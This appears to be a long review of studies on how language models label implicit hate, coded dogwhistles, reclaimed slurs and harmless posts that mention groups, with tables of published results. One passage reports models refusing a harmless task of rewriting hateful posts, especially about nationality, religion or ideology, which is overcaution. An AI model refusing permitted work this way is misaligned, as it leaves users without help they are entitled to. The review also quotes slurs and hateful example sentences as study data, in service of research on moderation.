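One of the missed comments was "There is hunger and illiteracy in the land. Only in Nigeria." GPT-4 did not flag it because it detected no personal attack. It seems to have checked for an insult aimed at an individual, although the prompt's definition also covered general rudeness. The human raters probably reacted to the second sentence, which makes the remark about poverty contemptuous of Nigeria.

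GPT-4 also tended not to flag opinions, especially those phrased as questions. One such comment defended cheap goods and asked, "Why do you think that's not beneficial?" Most of the five people who rated it found it at least moderately toxic, but someone reading it on its own might well disagree with them.

A lack of conversational context does not seem to explain most of the misses. In the Reddit moderation test, showing GPT-3.5 the comment that a post replied to corrected 40% of its false alarms but only 6% of its misses. The missed posts had broken all sorts of forum rules, so many of them were not implicit attacks. On r/worldnews, GPT-3.5 also missed some open insults, including a comment that called another user a moron.

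### Noticing hate but mislabelling it

Text-davinci-003 often recognised an implicit post as hateful but labelled the hate explicit. Merging the explicit and implicit classes removes that error but doesn't correct the implicit posts that the model labelled harmless, about 279 of 710 in the earlier reconstruction. Calling implicit hate explicit remained the model's most common mistake with implicit posts even after definitions were added to the prompt.

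The model's choice of label is sometimes easy to defend. ElSherief and colleagues removed tweets containing known slurs and swear words before annotation, so most of the openly hostile tweets that remained lacked the words people associate with explicit hate. They give "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as an example of an implicit threat. But Roy and colleagues used definitions that describe explicit hate as open and direct, and that description fits the sentence quite well.

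In Ziems and colleagues' test, models sorted posts into six kinds of implicit hate, so they could put an attack in the wrong category but couldn't miss it altogether. The researchers studied 50 misclassified posts and found that the models had overlooked even strong cues. For example, the phrase "kill white people" was a sign of white grievance in this dataset, because such posts present white people as victims. The models misclassified all three sampled posts with cues of this kind. They also overlooked violent words that signalled a threat.

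The specialist labels probably explain more of these errors than a failure to infer implied meaning does. Text-davinci-003 chose "stereotype" for 71% of the posts that belonged in other categories, and the models tended to use that label for any post that named a group. Six of the 50 errors did involve posts that required an understanding of humour, and two involved posts that required political or social knowledge. In another five, the model had picked a second category that also fitted.

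### Explaining an attack on request

The same model did much better when Ziems and colleagues asked it to state what a post implied. The posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, for which crowd workers wrote down the stereotype behind each post. A hired evaluator rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

| Source of the explanation | Faithful to the post | Coherent | Fluent | Preferred to the human answer |
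|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 | – |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 50% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 61% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which two of the researchers ranked the explanations. Text-davinci-003's lead in faithfulness was not statistically significant, but its leads in coherence and fluency were. The crowd workers' notes were also short and rough, which makes them a weak comparison. Still, the model matched them, which would be hard without knowing many of the stereotypes.

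A model asked to explain an attack doesn't have to make the hardest decision, which is whether there is an attack at all. Suppose a model puts the chance that the sentence about hiring women is an insult at 30%. It answers "no" at temperature 0 when asked whether the sentence is hateful. But it can still name the stereotype when asked what the insult implies, because that question assumes there is an insult. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, but only the first question requires it to weigh the hateful reading against the innocent one.

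Explanations are also easier to get right than labels, which have to match exactly. For example, "women are less qualified" and "women can't meet the standard" would both be good answers. Many of the posts also probably relied on familiar stereotypes, since ElSherief and colleagues report that 31% of the posts in this corpus are questions that set up a mean joke.

The explanation test can't show whether a model would also invent an insult for a harmless post, and there is some reason to worry that it would. When Roy and colleagues added an explanation to the prompt or asked for one, text-davinci-003 often labelled harmless tweets implicit hate. In the study by Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT answered "yes" for 80% of implicit hate tweets, but the question had already raised the possibility of implicit hate.

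### Coded terms

A dogwhistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second one for a particular group. For example, "cosmopolitan" usually means "worldly", but some antisemites use it to mean "Jewish". *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) collected 340 dogwhistles and tested whether GPT-3 knew their hidden meanings, using text-davinci-002 rather than text-davinci-003.

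The prompt was a question about what a term means, sometimes preceded by a definition of "dogwhistle" and sometimes with the word "secretly" added. The figures are the share of answers that contained the hidden meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| **No definition** | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| **Definition of "dogwhistle"** | 43.7% | 54.3% |

Someone who asks what "cosmopolitan" means normally wants the ordinary meaning, so the 8.5% is not really a failure. The model gave the hidden meaning of 80% of the terms in response to at least one prompt, so it could often supply that meaning but needed a hint. It gets no such hint when it is only asked to label whether a post is hateful.

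The model gave the right hidden meaning in 56% of answers about terms from politics and other offline settings, but in only 29% of answers about terms from internet culture. Emojis and recent terms were especially difficult. It missed "Let's Go Brandon", for example, a coded insult to President Biden that spread from October 2021, just after the model's training data ended. New coded terms will always cause this problem, and people have a reason to keep inventing them because a dogwhistle stops working once outsiders understand it.

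Recognition also varied by target. The model identified 65% of Islamophobic meanings, 53% of racist ones and 46% of antisemitic ones, but only 23% of transphobic ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that many transphobic terms were too new to appear often in the training data, or that people used them mainly in screen names and profiles.

Labeling a post takes more than knowing a word's hidden meaning, because many coded words are usually used innocently. Posts about "bankers", for example, are usually about people who work in banking. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) uses language models to separate coded from ordinary uses of the same word, and provides a large collection of coded examples for training.

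Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only five real examples of dogwhistles in context, and told it that each example contained one. It correctly identified and explained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner cities" but got only part of the answer right for two others. In the fifth, "Did you see Kyle?", the words "see Kyle" sound like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 linked the message to white supremacy, but its explanation relied on a made-up connection to a hand sign.

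Coded terms can also hide attacks that are otherwise explicit. Mendelsohn and colleagues filled the gap in hateful sentences such as "[group] are disgusting" with either a group's usual name or a dogwhistle for it. Perspective API gave the dogwhistle versions lower toxicity scores on average.

### Implicit hate and targets in newer studies

Newer models can help most when a detector has to work on unfamiliar data. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) took models that turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained them on labelled examples of implicit hate. Macro F1 improved by at most 1.10 points when the test posts came from the same dataset as the training posts, but by up to 20.35 points when they came from a different one. This is probably because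 older classifiers learn the vocabulary of one dataset, while embeddings from large language models also capture similarities between attacks that use different words.

This method needs labelled examples, so it does not show that zero-shot annotators have improved. GPT-5's very low score on Persian implicit hate in *ParsHate* suggests that the problem remains serious in at least some languages.

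In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4o, on 37 annotation tasks, with subjects ranging from humour to political ideology. In one task, the models had to identify the targets of 5,475 tweets from ElSherief and colleagues' dataset, choosing from 26 options. The researchers checked whether the models' labels led to the same statistical conclusions as human labels. Averaged over all the tasks, even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

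Errors in identifying targets can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 coded attacks on Muslims and 1,000 on transgender people, and a model detects them at the rates at which text-davinci-002 recognised the hidden meanings. It would find about 650 of the attacks on Muslims and 230 of those on transgender people, and a researcher counting its labels would conclude that Muslims were targeted almost three times as often.

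## Why does it flag harmless posts that mention a group?

Text-davinci-003 seems to have flagged posts for containing words that are common in hateful posts, such as a group's name or the word "racist", whether or not the post attacked anyone. Related models also over-flagged posts about politics and other contentious subjects. Researchers have suggested several causes, but the evidence for each is incomplete.

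Both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo overused the label "stereotype" in the test with six kinds of implicit hate. A post belongs in that category only if it links a group to particular characteristics. But in the errors that Ziems and colleagues examined, 86% of the posts that models wrongly labeled as stereotypes contained an identity term.

Every post in that test was hateful, so the false positives were hateful posts assigned the wrong category of hate, not harmless posts. Ziems and colleagues also don't report how many of the correctly labelled posts contained identity terms. Hateful tweets usually name a group. If 86% of all the tweets did, the figure would not show that identity terms caused the errors.

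### Harmless posts that models flagged

The test by Roy and colleagues did include harmless posts. Among those that text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and Flan-T5-large all flagged, the researchers found five types.

| Type | Dataset | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The word "racist" | Implicit hate | a complaint about people "who yell about how they're not racist" |
| News, statistics or opinion with sensitive words | Implicit hate | a tweet putting Black unemployment at more than double the white rate |
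| Pro-white remarks | Implicit hate | a tweet asking how "appreciating your heritage" is white privilege |
| Partisan opinion | ToxicSpans | a comment calling Justin Trudeau's leadership a "big, fat, failed experiment" |
| Remarks on the accuracy of political news | ToxicSpans | a comment pointing out that a headline about Donald Trump had changed |

None of the ToxicSpans examples attacks an ethnic or religious group, so an angry remark about politics could be enough to trigger a false alarm. Some of the flags on the tweets are easier to defend. The tweet about heritage also complains that "we're the only ones not allowed to do it", which sounds like white grievance, one of the dataset's categories of implicit hate. Crowd workers labelled it "not hate", and the experts did not review those labels.

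Roy and colleagues found these types with a prompt that gave definitions and asked for a reason. This prompt made text-davinci-003 especially prone to false alarms. On the implicit hate dataset, its accuracy fell to 0.36, and its recall averaged 0.50 across the three classes. Given the class sizes, these figures imply that the model flagged at least about half of the 1,329 harmless tweets. With the plain prompt, it flagged 26%, according to the earlier reconstruction.

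Kumar and colleagues counted the reasons for 100 of GPT-4's false alarms about toxicity. Crude language, including profanity and slurs, accounted for 34%, even when the comment was neutral or friendly. Tone accounted for 13%, sexual content for 10% and stereotypes for 8%. The researchers agreed with the model's label in most of the remaining cases.

They also report that GPT-4 often (47%) mistook the person a comment was about for the target of harassment. Their table has no row for this error, so it probably overlaps with the other reasons. One comment blamed a "foolish coach" for a team's results, and GPT-4 flagged it because the coach might find it hurtful. But the prompt defined a toxic comment as one likely to make someone leave a discussion, and the coach wasn't part of the conversation.

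### Offensive words, group names and charged subjects

Offensive words explain only part of the over-flagging. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o nearly 78,000 comments that people had judged harmless. About half of its false alarms were on comments without offensive terms. But the set had more than five times as many comments without offensive terms as with them, so the false alarm rate was much higher for comments that contained one.

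Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, removed posts with profanity before testing three models on implicit hate. The models were gpt-3.5-turbo and two open models, Meta's LLaMA-2-7b and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7b. Each prompt included six labelled examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. The table gives the approximate share of harmless tweets from the Latent Hatred collection that each model flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall.

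| Prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo | LLaMA-2-7b | Mixtral-8x7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 20% | 46% | 61% |
| Choose A (yes) or B (no) | 32% | 43% | 93% |
| Fill a blank with "hateful" or "neutral" | 25% | 63% | 99% |
| Yes or no, then explain | 26% | 33% | 51% |
| Yes or no, then name the target | 22% | 56% | 53% |

With the fill-in-the-blank prompt, Mixtral-8x7b labeled nearly every tweet hateful. Gpt-3.5-turbo was much more balanced, and with most prompts the hateful tweets it missed outnumbered the harmless ones it flagged.

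The same models rarely flagged harmless statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text. With the yes-or-no prompt, the false alarm rates were 0% for gpt-3.5-turbo, 5% for LLaMA-2-7b and 9% for Mixtral-8x7b. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between ToxiGen and the tweets to their content. A harmless ToxiGen statement might name a group in a calm context, such as Muslim migration in the 19th century, or describe feelings without naming a group. The harmless tweets often combine a group with a sensitive subject, such as the news item "vandals target black women Maryland home".

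If this is right, a group's name is most likely to cause a false alarm when it appears next to words like "vandals" and "target". The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it by changing one feature at a time. Their ToxiGen sample had only 260 statements, and the two collections differ in many other ways. For instance, the tweets came from extremist groups, so some of those labelled harmless may have been hateful.

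Wang and colleagues ran a controlled test of the subject's effect. They began each of 5,000 harmless comments with a short introduction, "In a discussion about *something*, *someone* commented", and changed only the subject and the speaker. The table shows how many more comments per 1,000 each model flagged than it did with a neutral introduction.

| Introduction mentions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
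|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +2.6 | +9.0 | +6.0 |
| Republicans | +1.6 | +11.6 | +10.6 |
| Democrats | 0.0 | +3.8 | +1.8 |
| The workplace | +1.4 | +3.6 | −5.4 |

Mentioning politics causes some false alarms, but at most about one extra per 100 comments. The effect could be larger when the subject is part of the comment itself. The test did not vary race, religion or gender, so it provides little evidence about most identity terms.

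### Learned associations

Some group names appear very often in insults and arguments on the web. A model trained mostly on web text may therefore treat these names as evidence of hostility, just as "refund" in a customer's email is evidence of a complaint. This works on average but fails on posts that use the same words for another purpose.

To look for such associations, Wang and colleagues asked three models to imagine who had written a comment and in what situation. (Asking the models directly why they had flagged a comment produced only vague answers.) A program then measured whether a topic, such as politics, was closer in meaning to the imagined scene or to the original comment:

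amplification = share of scenes closer to the topic − share of scenes further from it

Suppose 70% of the scenes for wrongly flagged comments are closer to politics than the comments were, and 30% are further away. The amplification is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it is only 0.1 for comments the model correctly passed, the difference of 0.3 suggests that the model associates wrongly flagged comments with politics.

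Politics, debate and conspiracy theories showed strong differences of this kind, while racial and gender topics showed little or none. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer false alarms than the two weaker models, but its false alarms were more strongly linked to political topics. These results fit the association theory, but an imagined scene does not show how the model reached its label. The comments were also under ten words long, with no offensive terms, and many probably named no group.

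Perspective API, an older kind of system, has the same problem with the term "gay". In the newer HateBench texts about gay people, Becker and colleagues found that it correctly flagged 87 hateful texts but also flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome". The gold labels came mostly from GPT-5-mini and may contain errors, but that sentence is clearly harmless. Perspective is a classifier trained on labelled comments, so it probably learned to associate "gay" with abuse. Language models may learn their associations from unbalanced training text, but this is still a conjecture because none of these studies examined the training data.

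### Safety training

Companies train chat models to avoid producing harmful content, and this may also make the models too likely to flag harmless posts. Wang and colleagues suggest safety training as a plausible contributor but did not test it.

The most relevant evidence is about refusals. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. The models often refused this harmless task, especially when the post targeted a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. Translating English posts into Chinese, having the model rewrite them and translating the results back greatly reduced refusals while preserving the content, so refusals must depend partly on a post's language, not just its meaning. But a model that refuses to rewrite a post might still label it correctly.

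Safety training can't be the whole explanation. In the test by Chiu and colleagues, Davinci, which had no instruction training, called more than half of the harmless comments hateful, although it performed so close to chance that this may only show a bias toward answering "yes". Updates to a chat model can also make it flag fewer comments. On the Reddit moderation task, Kumar and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 using the same prompts and comments. Median precision rose from 0.75 to 0.83, while median recall fell from 0.63 to 0.40. OpenAI had not explained the change, so its cause is unknown.

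### Prompts that suggest an offence

Asking "Is this post hateful?" suggests that the post might be hateful, and asking the model to explain the hate or name its target suggests this more strongly. This may be why text-davinci-003 often flagged harmless tweets when the prompt involved an explanation.

Asking for an explanation does not raise false alarms in every model. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it raised gpt-3.5-turbo's false alarm rate from 20% to 26% but lowered the rates of the other two models. Definitions can matter much more. In Kumar and colleagues' prompt comparison, Google's broad definition of toxicity caused most of GPT-3.5's false alarms.

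The prompt clearly affects how many harmless posts a model flags, but it is less certain whether it does so by implying that an offence has occurred. A broad definition can increase false alarms by telling the model to count rudeness, and asking for an explanation makes the task more complicated. A fairer test would give a model the same harmless posts and definitions, once with a neutral question and once with a leading one.

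### Can a confidence score identify the false alarms?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If wrong labels also tend to have lower confidence than right ones, a researcher can have a person check the low-confidence labels.

Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model for a percentage, checked how often it gave the same answer to different prompts, and read the probability of the token it chose. They then calculated the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 means confidence is useless for finding errors and 1 means it separates correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly.

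| gpt-3.5-turbo's confidence | Latent Hatred | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage it states | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Token probability | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Token probability worked best, but no method worked well on the extremist tweets, where the model made most of its mistakes.

Confidence also varied little with the difficulty of the dataset. For LLaMA-2-7b, most token probabilities and agreement scores were above 0.9 even on the difficult tweets. The confidence percentages in its output were mostly between 70% and 80%, which was closer to its accuracy, so they looked better calibrated. But the six examples in the prompt gave confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, averaging 73%, so the model may have copied them.

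Some current models do much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four models to rate their confidence in each label on HateCheck. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the score was 0.93 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.90 for DeepSeek Flash, but only 0.78 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax gave 84% of its wrong labels a confidence of at least 0.9, so a researcher who checked only its less confident labels would miss most of its errors.

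### Over-flagging in current models

In the same study, the four current models, which also included Hy4 Preview, labeled simple sentences about groups well, with balanced accuracies between 0.953 and 0.966. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. But HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen it in training, and its short sentences are much plainer than most real posts.

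Wang and Song also tested whether the models treated groups differently. They used 421 sentence templates, 96 of them harmless, and filled each with seven groups in turn. For each group, they calculated:

excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups in the same templates

Before this comparison, GLM seemed biased against posts about Black people. It flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about them and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Most of the other apparent differences in false alarms also shrank or disappeared.

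Every version of a template names a group, so this method can't show whether naming a group at all causes false alarms. GLM's low false alarm rates for the other six groups are better evidence that a group's name alone rarely causes a false alarm now.

The remaining over-flagging often involves abuse that isn't aimed at a protected group. All four models made the same mistake on 26 sentences, compared with fewer than three expected by chance, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such sentences "not hateful" because they don't attack a protected group, but the models seem to use a broader meaning of "hate speech". This might not matter to a platform that bans all abuse, but it would inflate a researcher's count of attacks on minorities.

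Naming a group can also make a model less likely to flag hateful posts. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce the gap for either model.

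On longer and less uniform texts, current models still tend to flag too many harmless ones. Most of GPT-5-mini's errors on the original HateBench texts were false alarms, and all nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested labeled comments hateful more readily than the median human rater.

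## Can it tell a reclaimed or quoted slur from an attack?

GPT-3 probably can't tell them apart reliably. Related models often mistook slurs for attacks when members of the insulted group used them among themselves, or when a writer quoted someone else to report or condemn what they said. People also disagree about many of these posts, so the models' errors are hard to count.

None of the studies below tested text-davinci-003 on a collection of reclaimed slurs or counterspeech, so most of this section is inferred from other models. The direct evidence is a few examples from Roy and colleagues. One is the photograph caption about a "dyke" in a Paris lesbian bar, which human annotators labelled offensive and all three models, including text-davinci-003, labelled normal. The caption also mentions a "femme" and a lesbian bar, so the models probably understood the slang, and the human label seems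 more likely to be wrong than theirs. The annotators may have reacted to the slur itself rather than to how the caption used it, which is an error researchers look for in models.

The same three models also flagged tweets that complained about racists. Those tweets resemble counterspeech, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

### When the speaker belongs to the group

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use to express pride or closeness. "Queer" is the most fully reclaimed slur in English, and many people now use it as an ordinary name for themselves. Most other slurs are still insults when a stranger uses them.

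Kumar and colleagues describe a comment saying that somebody "wears jean shorts." GPT-4 flagged it because the writer referred to him with a variant of the n-word, but the human raters did not find it toxic. Nothing else in the comment is insulting, and whether the word is an insult depends on who wrote it.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex to test this. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people whose Twitter profiles listed non-binary pronouns, and picked tweets in which a slur seemed not to be an insult but which Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker". They then filled each blank with eight words in turn,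 including "queer", "dyke" and "sissy".

Six transgender and non-binary annotators, two per post, judged whether each post would be harmful if written by a member of the group the slur names and if written by an outsider. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful if written by a member and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider.

The definition of harm accounts for part of that gap. Nine of its eleven criteria, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, apply only to outsiders. A member's post counts as harmful only if it makes someone reasonably fear injury or defends an oppressive system such as sexism. The annotators mostly found harm in members' posts when the writer aimed the slur at someone else, and never when the writer recalled being called the slur.

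Dorn and colleagues tested Detoxify, Perspective API, GPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral. The basic prompt for the three language models included the definition of harm but did not say who had written the post. Measured against the annotators' labels for posts written by group members, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts, but its precision was only 0.18. Annotators considered more than four in five of the posts it flagged harmless when written by a member. Flagging every post would have given a precision of about 0.16, so a flag from GPT-3.5 barely raised the probability that a post was harmful.

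Two further prompts included a sentence about the speaker, such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." One of them also had four worked examples with explanations. The table gives F1 for detecting harm in posts by group members.

| Model | Speaker not stated | Speaker stated | Speaker stated, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
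| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Adding to the prompt that an outsider had written the post raised Llama 2's recall on harmful posts from 0.54 to 0.80, but when the prompt identified the writer as a group member, the model flagged posts about as often as it did without that information.

The worked examples helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 most, though a prompt with examples is no longer zero-shot. With the examples, GPT-3.5 caught 53% of outsiders' harmful posts, down from 80% when the prompt only identified the speaker. No model's precision on members' posts rose above 0.40, even with the examples.

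The models' scores also depended heavily on which slur filled the blank. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores with the basic prompt, compared with at most 5% in the human labels. Adding information about the speaker reduced this dependence.

Some posts contain clues that the writer belongs to the group being discussed, such as the word "us" in the template "some of us are actually really dumb". On the 464 posts with such clues, F1 was even lower, at most 0.24, and Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use the clues. The scores are weak evidence for that. The published recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, so flagging every post would give a precision of 0.03. GPT-3.5's precision of 0.05 corresponds to 14 correct flags and roughly 270 wrong ones, a false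 alarm rate of about 60%. That rate is bad, but as far as the published figures allow a comparison, it is no worse than the model's rate on the whole collection.

The collection is also harder to classify than ordinary posts by queer writers, because Detoxify had already scored every original tweet as toxic. The error rates therefore show that the models make this mistake, but they don't measure how often it happens on a real platform.

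### Three slurs and eight newer systems

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran a broader test on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). Members of the communities these words insult had labelled the posts for an earlier project, which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) describe in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*.

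Four of the systems were general language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a chat model that the paper calls WildChat. The other four were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Perspective API was an older baseline. The systems are older than the audit (GPT-4o came out in 2024), so the results don't show how the newest models perform.

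No system agreed reliably with the community's majority labels. Over all 300 posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word. On the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. The majority labeled about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would have matched that share of the labels. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

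WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, for an accuracy of 0.37. The Allen Institute designed it to screen requests to chatbots, which may be why it treats any post containing a slur as a harmful request. Llama Guard 3's answers varied more, but it flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates and put almost everything it flagged in its "hate" category. That category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which doesn't describe a friendly use of a reclaimed slur.

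Chance and Chang then added definitions to the prompt. They defined "reclaimed" as expressing pride, camaraderie or shared identity among members of the community, and "derogatory" as disparaging. F1 for detecting reclaimed use rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have fixed policies, so the researchers could not add the definitions to them.

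Adding a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 it would have scored by always answering "reclaimed". The statement lowered ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, but for the n-word the two reductions were almost the same (0.15 and 0.13). ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, as models often do when a definition changes, so it would miss more real attacks.

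The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. Without definitions, the models cited features of the post, such as laughing emojis or an affectionate tone, but with them they repeated the prompt's wording. "Identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" became leading terms in explanations of "reclaimed" labels for all three slurs. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of "derogatory" labels for the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. However, the two effects aren't measured on a common scale, and a gain of 0.27 in F1 is a considerable change in decisions.

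The prompt with definitions also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community, whereas the plain prompt did not mention the author. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that instruction rather than from the definitions.

This matters because the gold labels depend on the same assumption. The annotators answered the question about reclamation assuming that the author was a member of the group. When asked separately whether the use was derogatory, with no assumption about the author, they said yes in 58.5% of their answers. If most posts count as reclaimed under the first question and most answers to the second are "derogatory", a good number of posts must be both. A model that answered "derogatory" to the plain prompt could therefore agree with the annotators on the second question and still be marked wrong on the first.

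When scoring, Chance and Chang counted a post as derogatory whenever the majority found no reclamation in it, even if the post quoted a slur to condemn it or was a British post using the f-word to mean a cigarette.

At least one current model still has this problem. In Wang and Song's test, most of the sentences about Black people that GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged involved reclaimed slurs, although it rarely flagged other harmless sentences about groups.

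### Does a bare post contain enough information?

GPT-3 often doesn't tell a reclaimed or quoted slur from an attack, judging by how much people disagree. Chance and Pattichis's team had six to nine members of the relevant community label each post. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for their labels.

| Question | b-word | f-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, if the author is in the group? | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
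| Is the use derogatory? | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Should a model report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Should a model report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

All the annotators agreed on whether the slur was reclaimed in only 11% to 13% of posts, while six people flipping coins would agree on about 3%. The negative alpha for outsiders who use the n-word may overstate the disagreement. If nearly everyone would report such a post, chance agreement is so high that a few dissenting answers can push alpha to zero or below.

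On the n-word posts, the annotators agreed about reclamation no more than chance would predict. A majority vote over their answers is therefore a very unreliable standard, and a kappa near zero against it is little evidence of how well a model performs. Low agreement does not explain away WildGuard's poor result, however, because WildGuard gave almost the same answer to everything.

Several disagreements came from missing background. One tweet used the b-word for women and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One person took it as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, and another found it nonsensical. A paraphrased lyric containing the n-word, by the rapper Noname, makes sense only to a reader who recognises the song. In interviews, annotators also attributed their different readings to their upbringing and their personal history with the word.

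The annotators came from groups such as Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, so they were probably more alike in education and profession than the communities as a whole. A broader sample of annotators could disagree even more.

A system that sees only the text must judge a slur without knowing who wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores with the share of annotators who would want a post reported. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so Perspective API in effect scored posts as if no author were Black. For the f-word, the gaps were nearly equal for authors inside and outside the targeted group (0.31 and 0.30). For the b-word, the gap was slightly smaller for authors in the group (0.18 against 0.22).

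Clear rules can help people agree. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, pairs of annotators applied a detailed definition of harm and gave the same answer on 83% of posts by supposed group members and 69.5% of posts by supposed outsiders. (The paper also reports kappas of 0.80 and 0.60, which are too high for those percentages unless the calculation gave partial credit for near misses.) Chance and colleagues gave their annotators no training and asked what they personally would want a model to report. Röttger and colleagues found a similar contrast between detailed rules and personal opinion, although the Dorn and Chance studies also differed in their slurs and annotators.

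Even trained annotators often disagree about reclaimed slurs. Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021), in *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, trained experienced annotators for at least four weeks and had two of them label each of 5,000 tweets with images. The pairs initially agreed on 68.8% of the neutral tweets and 29% of the hateful ones, but on only 14% of the reclaimed uses and 15% of the counterspeech. An expert settled the disagreements. Botelho and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to missing context. They were surprised to find more agreement on implicit hate than on explicit hate, and suggest that one reason may be slurs whose author gives no sign of belonging to the targeted group.

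One remedy is to give the annotator or the model some information about whoever wrote the post. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts. They set one task with the post alone and another that added the user's biography. Biographies can mention a person's identity, but many don't, and some users would object to researchers or platforms using them this way.

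A post's wording can also reveal much about whether a slur is reclaimed. In *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026) did well in the competition with a simple classifier that weights words and short strings of letters. It learned from labelled posts which terms tend to accompany reclaimed use, whereas a zero-shot model has no labelled examples to learn from. However, this kind of classifier may learn patterns specific to one collection of posts and fail on another.

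### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to refer to fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to refer to the word itself. Reporting what someone else said is also mention. If Maria quotes a slur that her neighbour called her, she is repeating the word to report the neighbour's insult.

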